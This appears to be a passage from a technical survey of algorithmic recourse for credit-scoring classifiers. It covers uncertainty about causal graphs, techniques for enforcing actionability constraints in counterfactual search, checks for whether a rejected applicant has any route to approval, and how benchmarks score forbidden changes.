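The loan results in the table are for a logistic regression classifier. The single linear fit recommended small changes, but four out of five people who followed its recommendations would have been refused again. The Gaussian process recommended slightly larger changes, and everyone who made them would have been approved. The difference was much smaller with other classifiers. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the linear fit's recommendations would have led to approval 94% of the time.

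The meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, noted that the results covered only synthetic data and asked for an experiment on a real dataset. Such an experiment would show that the method runs on real records, but not how often its advice works, because a lending dataset doesn't show what would have happened to each applicant if they had followed the advice.

Majumdar and Valera (2024), who developed the CARMA method, agree that experts can often draw the causal graph, but say that earlier approximations of the equations weren't accurate enough for individual advice.

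### When the graph is uncertain

Experts may also disagree about the graph, and data often can't show which version is right, because several graphs can imply the same statistical patterns even when some of their arrows point in opposite directions. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank can't tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both graphs, because the result no longer depends on which one affects the other.

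Their method takes all the graphs that fit the same patterns, fits a Gaussian process model to each and searches for one action that works under every graph. Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose the lender's model looks only at debt and the applicant can change only her savings. Saving more might work under a graph where savings affect debt, but nothing she does will help under one where debt affects savings.

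A looser version of the method requires the action to work under only a specified share of the graphs. Users can give more weight to graphs they find more likely. The researchers tested both versions on 1,000 simulated people who had been refused, using a chain of 20 features compatible with 20 graphs.

| Requirement | People who received advice | Advice that passed a second check on the fitted models | Advice that worked under the true model |
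|---|---|---|---|
| Works under all 20 graphs | 341 | 229 | 251 |
| Works under at least 80% of graphs | 436 | 436 | 184 |

Under the looser requirement, 95 more people received advice, but the advice helped 67 fewer people. All 436 recommendations passed the second check, yet fewer than half worked. The 80% requirement lets an action fail under four graphs, and one of those may be the true graph, so a high pass rate on the fitted models is poor evidence that the advice is reliable.

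Requiring advice to work under fewer candidate graphs can help when people have few options. In a loan simulation with eight candidate graphs, applicants could change their education, income or loan amount but couldn't add to their savings directly. Only 19 of 1,000 received advice that worked under all eight graphs. Requiring it to work under only four raised that number to 202, and more people succeeded under the true model. Letting applicants add directly to their savings, which have a direct effect on the decision, helped more. Over 90% then received advice under either requirement.

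Users of this method supply a set of candidate graphs instead of choosing a single one. Li and colleagues suggest finding the candidates with causal discovery, which infers possible graphs from statistical patterns in the data. Errors in causal discovery, or a hidden common cause, can leave the true graph out of the set. The number of candidates can also grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unclear. The researchers haven't tested the method on densely connected graphs.

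### When circumstances change before the next application

The three-step calculation assumes that a person's unobserved factors stay the same. That makes sense when asking what would have happened in the past, but an applicant will reapply in the future, when her circumstances may be different. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* illustrates this with a student who fails an exam and gets advice to attend the teaching assistants' office hours before retaking it. The score is

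score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours is 1 if the student attends and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 1. The other three factors are unobserved and follow normal distributions centred on zero. Suppose the student didn't attend and scored 0. With the unobserved factors fixed, attending would raise the score to exactly 1, so the three-step calculation predicts a pass.

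By the second exam, however, the student's ability will be much the same, but their stress and sleep may have changed. If both vary as they did for the first exam, the chance of passing is 50%. If students also average one unit more stress and one unit less sleep before a retake, the chance falls to about 14%. The advice still helps, but it is much less likely to work than the original calculation suggests.

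To estimate such chances, a lender needs to know how much a person's unobserved factors stay the same after the action. The paper measures this by comparing the person's percentile on the feature before and after the action, among people with the same values for the feature's causes. The lender can't learn how closely the two percentiles are related from ordinary data, which contain only one record per person. It can try several assumptions about this relationship and see how much the results differ, or collect records from people before and after they follow its advice.

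These paired records also help us choose between models A and B. If unobserved factors barely change, a person's later record nearly shows the counterfactual outcome, which the earlier data couldn't reveal. If people who score high before the course also score high afterwards, that is evidence against model B.

Paired records have a selection problem. Only people the lender refused have a reason to follow the advice, and those who follow it may be more determined or better off than those who don't. The paper's methods can correct for differences that appear in the data but not for unobserved ones, and they still need a causal graph without hidden common causes.

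### The objection that nobody knows the true model

Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that their original method needs a causal model that is rarely available. Later research still needs one. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assumes that a structural causal model is available and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

They reply that methods without a causal model make causal assumptions too. Advising an applicant to earn 100 while savings stay at 25 assumes either that salary doesn't affect savings or that the applicant can keep savings at 25 without effort. Those assumptions are often less realistic than a rough causal model. But a rough model can also do harm, as the single linear fit did in the loan simulation, so this reply supports using causal knowledge only with an honest estimate of its uncertainty.

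Wachter and colleagues can also argue that a counterfactual explanation describes only the bank's model. "You would have been approved with a salary of 100 and savings of 25" is correct regardless of what causes what in the world, but an applicant can't learn from it what will happen if she gets a raise.

A lender can rely less on a causal model by preferring actions with few side effects. In the loan example, a deposit of 5 works as long as savings don't affect salary, even if the lender doesn't know the 30% figure. The deposit may be harder for the applicant than a raise, and her personal limits may rule it out, so the lender could offer both as alternatives.

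It can also tell the applicant what her whole record should look like when she reapplies. For example, it could advise her to raise her salary to 85 and reapply once her savings reach 28. The causal model predicts that the raise will bring her savings to 28, but if they are still at 26 after the raise, she will know that she needs to save more before applying. As long as the bank hasn't changed its model, it will approve her at 85 and 28, even if the causal equation was wrong.

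## Making a search method obey the constraints

An action set states which changes a person can make, but a search method obeys these rules only if someone builds them in. Some methods apply the rules at every step, while others search without them and then correct or discard any results that break them. The choice affects whether the advice obeys the rules and what a lender can conclude when a search finds nothing.

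### Repairing a counterfactual after the search

The easiest approach is to search without rules and then restore any fixed feature to its original value. A small example shows the problem. Suppose a model uses two features, a and b, and approves anyone whose score is at least 0:

score = 2a + b − 4

An applicant has a = 1 and b = 1, so her score, 2a + b − 4, is −1. The model approves scores of at least 0. Feature a is immutable, but a search that ignores this finds the nearest approved point, (1.4, 1.2), at a distance of 0.45. If the program then restores a to 1, the score is 2 + 1.2 − 4 = −0.8, and the model still rejects her.

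The repair fails because the change in a supplied 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the 1-point rise the score needed. For a linear model and straight-line distance, each feature's share of the rise is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The nearest counterfactual also lies exactly on the boundary between approval and rejection, so restoring any feature whose change raised the score will lose the approval.

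Keeping *a* fixed from the start gives *b* = 2, at a distance of 1. This is more than twice as far, but the applicant can make the change. A program could also restore *a* and continue searching with it locked, which gives the same answer here. At the very least, it should rerun the model after every repair. Otherwise it may report a counterfactual as valid based on the model's output for an earlier version.

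### Zeroing gradients and projecting values

Many methods use gradient descent. They calculate how the model's output responds to each feature, take a small step towards approval, and repeat. To keep a feature fixed, the program sets its entry in the gradient to zero before each step. In the example, the gradient of the score is (2, 1). Zeroing the first entry leaves (0, 1), so the search changes only b and stops at 2.

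To keep a feature within a range, the program can take a step and then project the result, moving any value outside the range to the nearest permitted one. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for ranges and zeroes the gradient for fixed features and forbidden directions. Projection can work better for directions too. Suppose age can only rise from 33, and the search has raised it to 36 when 35 would be enough. A program that blocks every downward step stays at 36, while one that projects onto ages of 33 and above can go back to 35.

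Both techniques guarantee that the result obeys rules about single features, as long as nothing changes the record afterwards. Rules that link features need a projection that handles them together, since clipping age and education separately could still add a degree while leaving age at 33. The search also needs the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on ordinary decision trees. Zeroing is difficult for methods such as REVISE, which searches a compressed representation of the data. One coordinate in that representation can affect many features, so age has no gradient entry of its own to set to zero.

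*ElliCE* enforces the constraints by zeroing gradients and projecting values. These constraints changed the advice for the German Credit applicant whose closest counterfactual meant waiting ten years, as follows.

| | Original | Closest counterfactual | With fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount (marks) | 10,127 | 7,584 | 7,073 |
| Duration (months) | 48 | 37.1 | 34.7 |
| Age | 44 | 54.1 | 44 |
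| Number of credits | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Telephone | None | None | Registered |

With the rules in place, the applicant has to borrow 511 marks less than in the closest counterfactual, repay the loan about two months sooner and register a telephone. The closest counterfactual also includes 0.29 of a credit, because the search treated the number of credits as continuous. Holding that number fixed removed the fraction, but a count that is allowed to change must also be restricted to whole numbers. One applicant can't show how much extra change such rules require on average.

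### Penalising violations

A penalty makes forbidden changes expensive without ruling them out. Suppose the search in the example still requires approval, but minimises the squared distance plus μ times the squared change in a. The best change in a is then

2 / (5 + μ)

This is 0.4 without a penalty, 0.2 when μ = 5 and 0.02 when μ = 95. It never reaches zero, and resetting a to its original value when μ = 95 still leaves a score of −0.04. Penalizing the absolute change does bring it to zero here once the penalty's weight is at least 4, but the weight needed depends on the model and the person. Penalties are therefore better suited to preferences than to hard limits.

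RealAC, a method by Arefeen and colleagues, combines a penalty with a mask. A neural network proposes a new record, and the penalty discourages changes to features that the user has frozen. The mask then restores those features to their original values. RealAC avoids the problem with late repairs because it checks the model's decision on the corrected record, so the network learns to compensate by changing other features.

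Across five datasets, between 98.1% and 100% of RealAC's counterfactuals were valid. On Adult, its validity was almost the same as MCCE's, which samples realistic records. But RealAC's average distance was 1.61, compared with 0.48 for MCCE, partly because RealAC changed categorical features more often. The comparison tables don't show how often the other methods changed frozen features, so some of their shorter distances may come from changes the user ruled out.

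Freezing more features also reduced validity and increased distance on Sangiovese, an artificial dataset with 13 features, although performance stayed high with up to about six frozen features.

RealAC uses a separate penalty to preserve relationships between features. It compares their mutual information, a measure of how much one feature reveals about another, before and after the change. Arefeen and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss exact rules. In one of their artificial datasets, two features always add up to 100. Mutual information would be just as high if they always added up to 90, so the penalty can't identify the correct total, and the rule has to be added to the search explicitly.

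### Filtering candidates and removing graph edges

Filtering needs only the model's predictions. A program generates many candidates, discards those that break a rule, and returns the closest remaining one that receives the desired prediction. A second version of *ElliCE* uses training records as the candidates. Kothari and colleagues provide a routine for the rule check. It tests whether a proposed change belongs to a person's action set, and it also works for continuous features.

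Every counterfactual that passes the filter obeys its rules, but the filter can't recover a candidate the generator never produced. In the example, a program that draws a and b at random from continuous ranges will almost never draw exactly 1 for a, so the filter will discard nearly everything. It is better to hold fixed features constant while generating candidates and leave the more complicated rules to the filter.

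FACE applies rules to a graph whose edges connect similar records in the data. It looks for a short path from the applicant to an approved record, preferably through regions with plenty of data. Removing every edge that changes a fixed feature guarantees that no path changes it. Similarly, removing every edge that lowers age prevents any path from lowering it. A limit on total change needs another check, because five steps that each add two years to someone's age satisfy a two-year limit individually but add ten years in total.

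FACE needs only predictions and a dataset, but whoever runs it has to remove the edges that break a constraint. In the benchmark by Pawelczyk and colleagues, one version of FACE changed almost everyone's age on Give Me Some Credit, so some edges that change age must have been left in. The fact that a method can enforce a rule therefore doesn't show that a particular experiment enforced it.

### Integer programming and logic solvers

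An integer program combines the model's formula with equations and inequalities that define the action set, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. A solver then finds the action that requires the least effort while satisfying every constraint, or proves that no such action exists. The tool from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* works this way for linear models.

This approach needs the model's full parameters and a formula that the solver can handle. Kothari and colleagues warn that the problem can become too large to solve for deep neural networks and models that combine many trees. The guarantee also covers only the rules written into the program. The linear tool can't express rules that link features, which is why so much of its advice for HELOC broke the full set of rules.

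Wang and colleagues use a logic solver for data in which features have normal ranges, such as a heart rate between 60 and 100. Their method moves abnormal values to the nearest end of the normal range and looks for sets of these moves in which every move is necessary to change the prediction. The solver needs only the model's predictions, and users can add rules about actionability or causes as logical clauses. If the solver finds no such set, other values might still work. For example, a heart rate of 100 may be too high for the desired prediction when 90 would be low enough.

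The techniques compare as follows.

| Technique | Guaranteed to obey the rules? | Model access | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing gradients | Yes, for fixed features | Gradients | Locking features in a gradient search |
| Projection | Yes, for rules built into the projection | Gradients, for the usual search | Ranges and directions |
| Penalty | No | Usually gradients | Preferences |
| Filtering | Yes, for rules the filter checks | Predictions | Models that reveal only their decisions |
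| Removing graph edges | Yes, for rules that carry over from each step to the whole path | Predictions and a dataset | Gradual change through realistic records |
| Integer programming | Yes, for all rules in the program | Full parameters | Finding the cheapest action or proving that none exists |

A lender can combine these methods, for example by generating candidates with a gradient search that has locked features, then checking the linking rules with an integer program.

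### Telling a failed search from a person with no option

Now suppose b can't exceed 1.5. The applicant's best permitted record is (1, 1.5), which scores −0.5, so she has no recourse. A gradient search with projection would raise b to 1.5 and stop without finding an approval. A search can also fail even when a permitted record would be approved, because it took too few steps or tried too few candidates. The applicant sees the same empty result in both cases, but the lender should reconsider its model in the first and run a better search in the second.

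Kothari and colleagues applied DiCE to HELOC with XGBoost, a model built from many decision trees. DiCE returned no advice for 42.7% of rejected applicants. About half of them, 21.1% of all those rejected, had recourse that DiCE missed, while the other 21.6% had none. Trying different parameters, as DiCE's error message suggests, can help only the applicants who have recourse.

To separate the two cases, the study allows a method three outputs. It returns "yes" if it finds a permitted action that leads to approval and "no" if it proves that every permitted action leads to rejection. Otherwise it must abstain.

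The proof uses a reachable set, the list of all records a person could reach. An integer program finds the smallest permitted action, adds the resulting record to the list, excludes that action and searches again until no actions remain and the list is complete. The lender then runs the model on every record, and if it rejects them all, the person has no recourse. If b can only be 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5, the applicant's list has four records, with scores of −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5, so she has no route to approval.

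This check works for any model because it needs only the model's predictions, and a lender can reuse the list when the lender changes models. The list can grow exponentially with the number of features. To limit this, the program splits the features into groups that no rule connects, makes a short list for each group and combines them. If the program runs out of time, the incomplete list can still show that someone has recourse, but not that they have none.

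Even the most accurate model can reject people who have no way to change the decision. In the paper's example, a lender knows only whether people have applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both answers can change from no to yes but never back, so anyone with two yeses can change neither. Of the 42 such people in the data, 27 failed to repay and 15 repaid, so the most accurate model rejects all 42.

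If a model wrongly rejects a smaller share of good borrowers than the share who are in someone's reachable set, it must approve at least one record in that set. In the illustration, 15 of the 90 good borrowers have two yeses, so a model that wrongly rejected fewer than 15 good borrowers would have to approve people with two yeses. The most accurate model wrongly rejects exactly 15, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

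On real lending data, the share of rejected applicants without recourse depended heavily on the model.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German Credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest ranked applicants about equally well, with AUC scores of 0.788 and 0.785 on new data (0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking). A lender could therefore reduce the share of applicants without recourse by nine percentage points through its choice of model, with almost no change in AUC. On Give Me Some Credit, the random forest left almost nobody without recourse, but its AUC was only 0.793, against 0.844 for XGBoost.

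These proofs depend on the action set. Some people in the bottom row may have recourse after all, because the rules for real-estate loans in Give Me Some Credit contradict each other. When people disagree about the rules, Kothari and colleagues recommend using only those that everyone accepts. Anyone without recourse under these looser rules has none under stricter ones either. But a person who has recourse under the shared rules may lose it through personal limits, so the check can expose a harmful model but can't certify that a model is safe.

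### Continuous features and whole groups

A complete list is impossible if a feature can take any value in a range. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw a random sample of reachable records instead, which also allows for side effects that vary by chance. They estimate responsiveness, the probability that a randomly drawn permitted change leads to the desired decision. If none of n draws succeeds, a lender can conclude with 95% confidence that responsiveness is below a threshold τ, provided that

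n > log 0.05 / log(1 − τ)

A threshold of 1% requires 299 draws, and a threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995. The result does not prove that no recourse exists. If the model would approve only one of 100,000 equally likely records, the sample would almost certainly miss it, but an applicant who knew about that record could aim for it.

Sampling can also help identify which rule blocks an applicant. The lender relaxes one rule at a time and measures how much responsiveness rises. In the example, no draw succeeds when b must lie between 1 and 1.5. If the upper limit rises to 2.5, a third of the draws succeed, so relaxing that limit alone would give the applicant a route to approval.

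Lenders also need to know whether people who haven't applied yet would have recourse. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) checks whole groups at once for linear models by looking for a contradiction between the permitted changes and the requirement for approval. In the example, a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1.5 imply that 2a + b ≤ 3.5, but approval requires 2a + b ≥ 4, so nobody whose fixed value of a is 1 or less has recourse.

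Checking only the people in the training data can wrongly suggest that everyone in a group has recourse. In HELOC, such a check suggested this for 91.6% of 155 groups defined by immutable features. The group method, which covers every permitted combination of features, confirmed it for only 54.2%. Some of those combinations may not occur in any real applicant, so the difference doesn't show how many people would be affected.

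The method can also audit a model without data about people. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a Pennsylvania sentencing tool that scores offenders on 37 features and counts anyone below 5 points as low risk. They held age and gender fixed and let every other feature change, including criminal history, but still found two groups, defined only by age and gender, whose members could never be classed as low risk.

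### Building constraints into the model's training

If a model leaves people without recourse, a better search method won't help, and the lender has to change the model. The lender can choose another model, remove features that prevent recourse or add features that people can influence. Altmeyer and colleagues instead change how the model learns.

During training, their program generates counterfactuals with the fixed features locked. It pairs each one with a real record from the desired class and adjusts the model to treat the real record as more typical of that class than the counterfactual. This trains the model to require realistic changes. Before comparing the two, the program copies the counterfactual's values for the fixed features into the real record, so the model learns only from differences in the other features. The program also uses unfinished counterfactuals to make the model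 less sensitive to very small changes in the input.

The paper proves that protecting a feature in this way makes the model less sensitive to it relative to the other features, under these conditions:

- The model is a linear classifier that converts its scores into probabilities with the standard softmax function.
- Within each class, the features are normally distributed and uncorrelated, and each feature has the same variance in every class.
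- At least one of the other features can change and helps to distinguish the classes.

Lending data are unlikely to meet the second condition, since features such as age and income tend to be correlated. The result also doesn't imply that the model will ignore the protected feature or that everyone will have recourse.

The experiments used neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The table compares conventional training with counterfactual training on four real datasets, with age fixed in each. In the California housing data, this is the age of the buildings.

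| Dataset | Change in cost | Sensitivity to age, before and after | Validity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | −4% (not significant) | 0.74, 0.48 | 99%, 70% |
| California housing | −44% | 0.05, 0.04 | 100%, 100% |
| Credit-card default | +18% | 0.20, 0.00 | 100%, 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16, 0.71 | 100%, 97% |

The cost of recourse fell sharply on two datasets, but the results don't fit the explanation that lower sensitivity to age reduces cost. On Give Me Some Credit, the cost fell sharply although the model became more sensitive to age. On the credit-card data, the cost rose although sensitivity to age fell to zero. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that, on the credit-card data, the added difficulty of making counterfactuals more realistic probably outweighed the benefit of lower sensitivity to age.

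The method also carries risks. A model that relies less on a protected feature can still use a proxy for it, such as "husband" for sex in the Adult dataset. A lender could also shift the model towards features that are harder for disadvantaged groups to change, such as education. The search must still hold age fixed, because training only reduces the model's reliance on it.

The cost figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so on the Adult dataset they leave out the 30% of cases in which the search failed after counterfactual training. Altmeyer and colleagues say that longer searches can raise validity, but some of the people in those cases may have no recourse. A lender could find out whether they do by grouping continuous features into ranges and checking each person's reachable set under the new model.

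## Scoring forbidden changes

A counterfactual search can fail by returning nothing, by returning a record that the model still rejects, or by returning one that requires a change the applicant can't make. Validity reflects the second failure and sometimes the first. Violation scores measure the third, but papers calculate them differently, and a method can do well on one score because it does badly on another.

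### Three measures and their denominators

Suppose a researcher tests a method on N rejected applicants and it returns a counterfactual for n of them. Let vᵢ be the number of immutable features that applicant i's counterfactual changes. Then

violation count = (sum of vᵢ over all counterfactuals returned) / n

violation rate = (number of counterfactuals with vᵢ ≥ 1) / n

constrained success rate = (number of applicants with a valid counterfactual and vᵢ = 0) / N

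| Measure | Denominator | Applicants with no counterfactual | Original features or encoded columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation count | Counterfactuals returned | Left out | Original features, because counting columns changes the score |
| Violation rate | Counterfactuals returned | Left out | Original features, though columns normally give the same score |
| Constrained success rate | All applicants tested | Count as failures | Original features, though columns normally give the same score |

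Papers don't use these names consistently. Redelmeier and colleagues use "violation rate" for the average number of fixed features changed, so it can exceed 1. One method scores 1.44 on Adult with two features fixed. The closest published measure to the constrained success rate is "Served %" in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, which is the share of people who receive at least one valid counterfactual that obeys both the actionability rules and the available causal rules.

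Validity scores also depend on the denominator. On Adult, one method that Redelmeier and colleagues tested returned counterfactuals for only 554 of 1,000 people, and 139 of those were valid. They report a success rate of 0.25, which is 139 out of 554, but the rate would be 0.14 as a share of everyone tested. Ahmed and colleagues divide by everyone tested, so their validity figures aren't comparable with that 0.25.

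One solution is to report missing counterfactuals separately. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (2024) reports coverage, the share of people who receive any counterfactual, and *CONFEX* (2025) reports a failure rate, the share of runs that return none. Replacing a missing counterfactual with the applicant's original record would be a mistake because, as Redelmeier and colleagues point out, the original record changes nothing and so scores better than every real counterfactual if validity is ignored.

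### A comparison over 100 applicants

Suppose three methods try to help the same 100 rejected applicants, and the feature list fixes age, sex, race and native country.

- Method A returns 100 valid counterfactuals, 40 of which change one fixed feature.
- Method B returns 70 valid counterfactuals with no forbidden changes, and nothing for the other 30 applicants.
- Method C returns 100 counterfactuals, of which 90 are valid. Ten of the valid ones change all four fixed features, and the other 90 counterfactuals change none.

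| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation count | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Violation rate | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Validity, out of all applicants | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Validity, out of counterfactuals returned | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Constrained success rate | 60% | 70% | 80% |

A and C have the same violation count because 40 counterfactuals with one forbidden change each contain as many forbidden changes as 10 with four each. A is clearly worse for the applicants, since a single impossible change makes advice useless. The methods rank A, C, B by validity out of all applicants, but C, B, A by constrained success rate.

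The constrained success rate is the share of applicants who would still have advice if the lender checked every counterfactual and discarded the faulty ones. A lender that runs these checks should choose C. Without them, B may be safer, because C would give ten people impossible advice and another ten people advice that would not change the model's decision. Kothari and colleagues similarly regard forbidden advice as a silent failure that may harm people, and a missing answer as an obvious failure that is unlikely to.

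Validity and the violation rate don't determine the constrained success rate. C has a validity of 90% and a violation rate of 10%. If its ten forbidden counterfactuals had been the ten invalid ones, those two figures would be the same, but the constrained success rate would be 90% instead of 80%. Researchers therefore need to record both validity and violations for each person. The sample output in CARLA's *Benchmarking* notebook gives a violation count for each counterfactual (1, 1, 1, 2 and 1 for the first five) but only one success rate for the whole set. That rate is 1, so all five are valid, but their violations make them unusable. If the rate were lower, a reader couldn't tell which counterfactuals were invalid.

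The violation rate can't exceed the average violation count, so comparing the two is a quick way to check published tables. For DiCE on a dataset of New York homes, *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* reports an average of 0.71 broken constraints per counterfactual, but also that 97.1% of the counterfactuals break at least one, so the two figures can't cover the same set of constraints. A separate column gives an average of 0.33 for constraints on single records. The 0.71 probably leaves those out, since the two averages add up to 1.04, which is consistent with the 97.1%.

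### Encoded columns and small differences

Counting encoded columns would break the tie between A and C. Suppose age and sex take one column each, while race and native country have one column per category. Changing either race or country then alters two columns. Each of C's ten forbidden counterfactuals alters six columns, which raises its violation count to 0.60. A's count stays at 0.40 if all its forbidden changes are to age, but doubles to 0.80 if they are all to race. The violation rate and the constrained success rate stay the same, because a counterfactual that changes race counts once however many columns race takes up.

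The scorer should first convert each record back to its original features. If the conversion fails because a record has two active race columns, the scorer should count race as changed and report the encoding error separately.

Numerical features need a tolerance, since scaling a value and converting it back can turn an age of 33 into 32.9999998, which would count as a violation under an exact comparison. Methods that rebuild the whole record from a compressed representation leave larger differences. If the program scales ages from 17 to 90 onto a range from 0 to 1, a difference of 0.001 in the scaled value is about 27 days.

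Two measures in the same table can give inconsistent results if they treat small changes differently. Redelmeier and colleagues report that REVISE changed an average of 10.00 features on Give Me Some Credit, which has ten. REVISE must therefore have changed age, the only fixed feature, almost every time, but its violation count is 0.97. The violation measure most likely ignored some small changes in age that the sparsity measure counted.

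A workable rule is to count feature j as changed only if

|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| > εⱼ

with the tolerance εⱼ in the feature's own units. For age in whole years, half a year is reasonable. The scorer should then put the exact original value back and run the model again before deciding whether the counterfactual is valid. Otherwise a method could win approval by making an applicant four months younger, which the tolerance would hide.

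### Which rules a score covers

So far a violation has meant a change to an immutable feature. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a counterfactual is actionable only if every feature it changes is in the actionable set. This test would reject the sensible proposal in the worked example from Adult, a bachelor's degree at 36, because age is mutable but non-actionable. Counting only changes to immutable features is too lenient, since it accepts a credit score that rises for no reason. Changes to mutable but non-actionable features need a separate test of whether another change explains them.

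A benchmark should also score violations of direction and range limits separately. Suppose a counterfactual for the 33-year-old executive makes her white, lowers her age to 30 and has her work 65 hours a week. It breaks one rule of each kind, because race is immutable, age can't fall, and her range for hours stops at 60. A developer who sees only a total of three violations can't tell whether to lock a feature, block a direction or clip a value.

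A score for whether features change consistently with each other can't replace a score for whether each feature changes in a possible direction. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) presents a method for generating feasible counterfactuals and reports the percentage that satisfy its rules. One version of its rule for the Adult dataset requires age to rise if education rises, and not to fall if education stays the same. Neither condition applies if education falls, so a counterfactual that turned the executive into a 25-year-old with only a high-school diploma would pass, even though neither a person's age nor their level of education can fall.

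Separate scores for each requirement should be reported with a combined score. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* calculates the valid, actionable and causally consistent shares separately, over all the candidates a method generates. If those shares were 90%, 80% and 80%, anywhere from 50% to 80% of candidates could pass all three tests. Shares of candidates also don't measure how many people get a usable counterfactual. If a method generated 100 candidates per person and only one was usable, its share would be 1%, even though everyone got a usable one. A fair comparison of methods that return several counterfactuals also has to give each method the same number of attempts.

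*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists two ways to combine constraints: the fraction of counterfactuals that satisfy all of them, or a harmonic mean of the constraints satisfied. If every counterfactual obeys one rule and half obey another, the fraction is 50% and the harmonic mean of the two pass rates is 67%, compared with an ordinary average of 75%. The harmonic mean penalises a method for neglecting one rule, but it isn't a share of the counterfactuals, so the fraction is easier to interpret.

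A weighted violation count treats some violations as worse than others by multiplying each forbidden change by a severity weight wⱼ before adding them up. If age has a weight of 0.5 and the other fixed features have weights of 1, and all of A's forbidden changes are to age, A scores 0.20 and C scores 0.35. Weights can help a developer decide what to fix first. But researchers can also easily choose weights that improve a favoured method's score, so they should publish the weights with the feature list before running the experiment, and report the unweighted rate as well.

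### People with no feasible recourse

Suppose an exhaustive check proves that ten of the 100 applicants have no permitted route to approval. No method could score above 90%. Among the 90 applicants who have a route, C helps 89%, B 78% and A 67%. The ranking is the same, but C has much less room for improvement than its original score suggested.

The highest achievable score matters more when a benchmark compares results across models. On HELOC, Kothari and colleagues found recourse for a smaller share of the applicants rejected by a random forest than of those rejected by XGBoost, so even a perfect method would score nine points lower on the random forest.

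Their figures also let us sort every applicant XGBoost rejected into one of five groups, assuming that each answer DiCE returned changed the model's decision.

| Does the applicant have recourse? | DiCE's answer | Share of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Obeys the rules | 15.2% |
| Yes | Breaks a rule | 41.4% |
| Yes | None | 21.1% |
| No | Breaks a rule | 0.7% |
| No | None | 21.6% |

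DiCE gave usable advice to about 20% of the people who had recourse. Kothari and colleagues report that it gave forbidden advice to 42.1% of all rejected applicants. Forbidden advice made up 73% of the answers DiCE returned. A reader who mistook 42.1% for the share of DiCE's answers that were forbidden would wrongly conclude that most of them were usable.

Returning nothing was the right result in the last row, not a failure of the search. A benchmark should give a method credit for it only if the method reports that no recourse exists. The exhaustive check will run out of time for some applicants, who need a further category, "undetermined". Leaving them out would bias the results if the check tends to time out for people with many options, so it is better to calculate the score twice, once as if all of them had recourse and once as if none did.

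### Comparing costs between methods

Average costs mislead when methods help different people. Suppose B and C both give usable advice to the same 60 applicants, C alone helps another 20, and B alone helps another 10. B's advice always costs 1.2. C's costs 1.0 for the shared applicants and 4.0 for the 20 whom only C helps.

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost for everyone the method helps | 1.20 | 1.75 |
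| Average cost for the 60 people both help | 1.20 | 1.00 |

C looks as if it recommends larger changes only because it found advice for people with harder cases. The fair comparison includes only people for whom every method found advice, and C does best on that group. But this shared group tends to contain the easiest cases, and it shrinks with each method added: a method that helps only five people would reduce the comparison to those five. With many methods, it is better to compare them in pairs and report the size of each shared group.

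The costs must also use the same units. The same raise can have a different cost before and after an applicant states a preference, so *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* sets all personal weights to 1 when comparing costs between preference settings.

Of the 30 applicants whom only one of methods B and C helped, C helped 20 and B helped ten. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten, so a hundred applicants are too few to be sure that C is better.

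### Zeros and averages that mislead

A method whose search can return only counterfactuals that obey the rules will always score zero violations, even if its advice is poor. For this reason, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* reports no violation score for hard limits. It is more useful to measure how many people such a method helps and how much they would have to change.

In the experiments with denial constraints, the new method broke no constraints, while every counterfactual from DiCE on Adult broke at least one. DiCE's search did not include those constraints, so this contrast shows that the problem exists, but not that the new method solves it especially well. Much better evidence for the new method comes from a second comparison, in which the paper replaced each record that broke the constraints with the nearest real record that had the same fixed features. Real records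 obey the constraints, so this approach also scores zero violations. But with fixed features, the search for a real record failed in 10% to 20% of cases, and on three of the four datasets the records it found were 63% to 197% further away.

A score of zero violations is even weaker evidence when the method doesn't guarantee it. Ahmed and colleagues test at most 50 people for each combination of method, model and dataset. If a method broke no rules for 50 randomly chosen people, its true violation rate could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

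Averages can also hide who receives the forbidden advice. Suppose the ten people whom C tells to change their age, sex, race and native country are the only applicants over 60. C's violation rate is then 10% overall, but 100% for applicants over 60 and zero for everyone else. A's forbidden changes might instead be spread evenly, giving every age group a rate of 40%. If the ten applicants over 60 are also the ten people whom only B helped, C missed recourse that existed for all of them.

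C would still have the highest constrained success rate of the three, so a lender that looked only at this score would choose a method that never gives its older applicants usable advice. A benchmark should therefore report the rate for each group defined by an immutable feature, along with the group's size. Ten people over 60 are too few to draw conclusions about the method, even from a rate of 100%, so the benchmark should test more of them.

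## Testing whether causal constraints are respected

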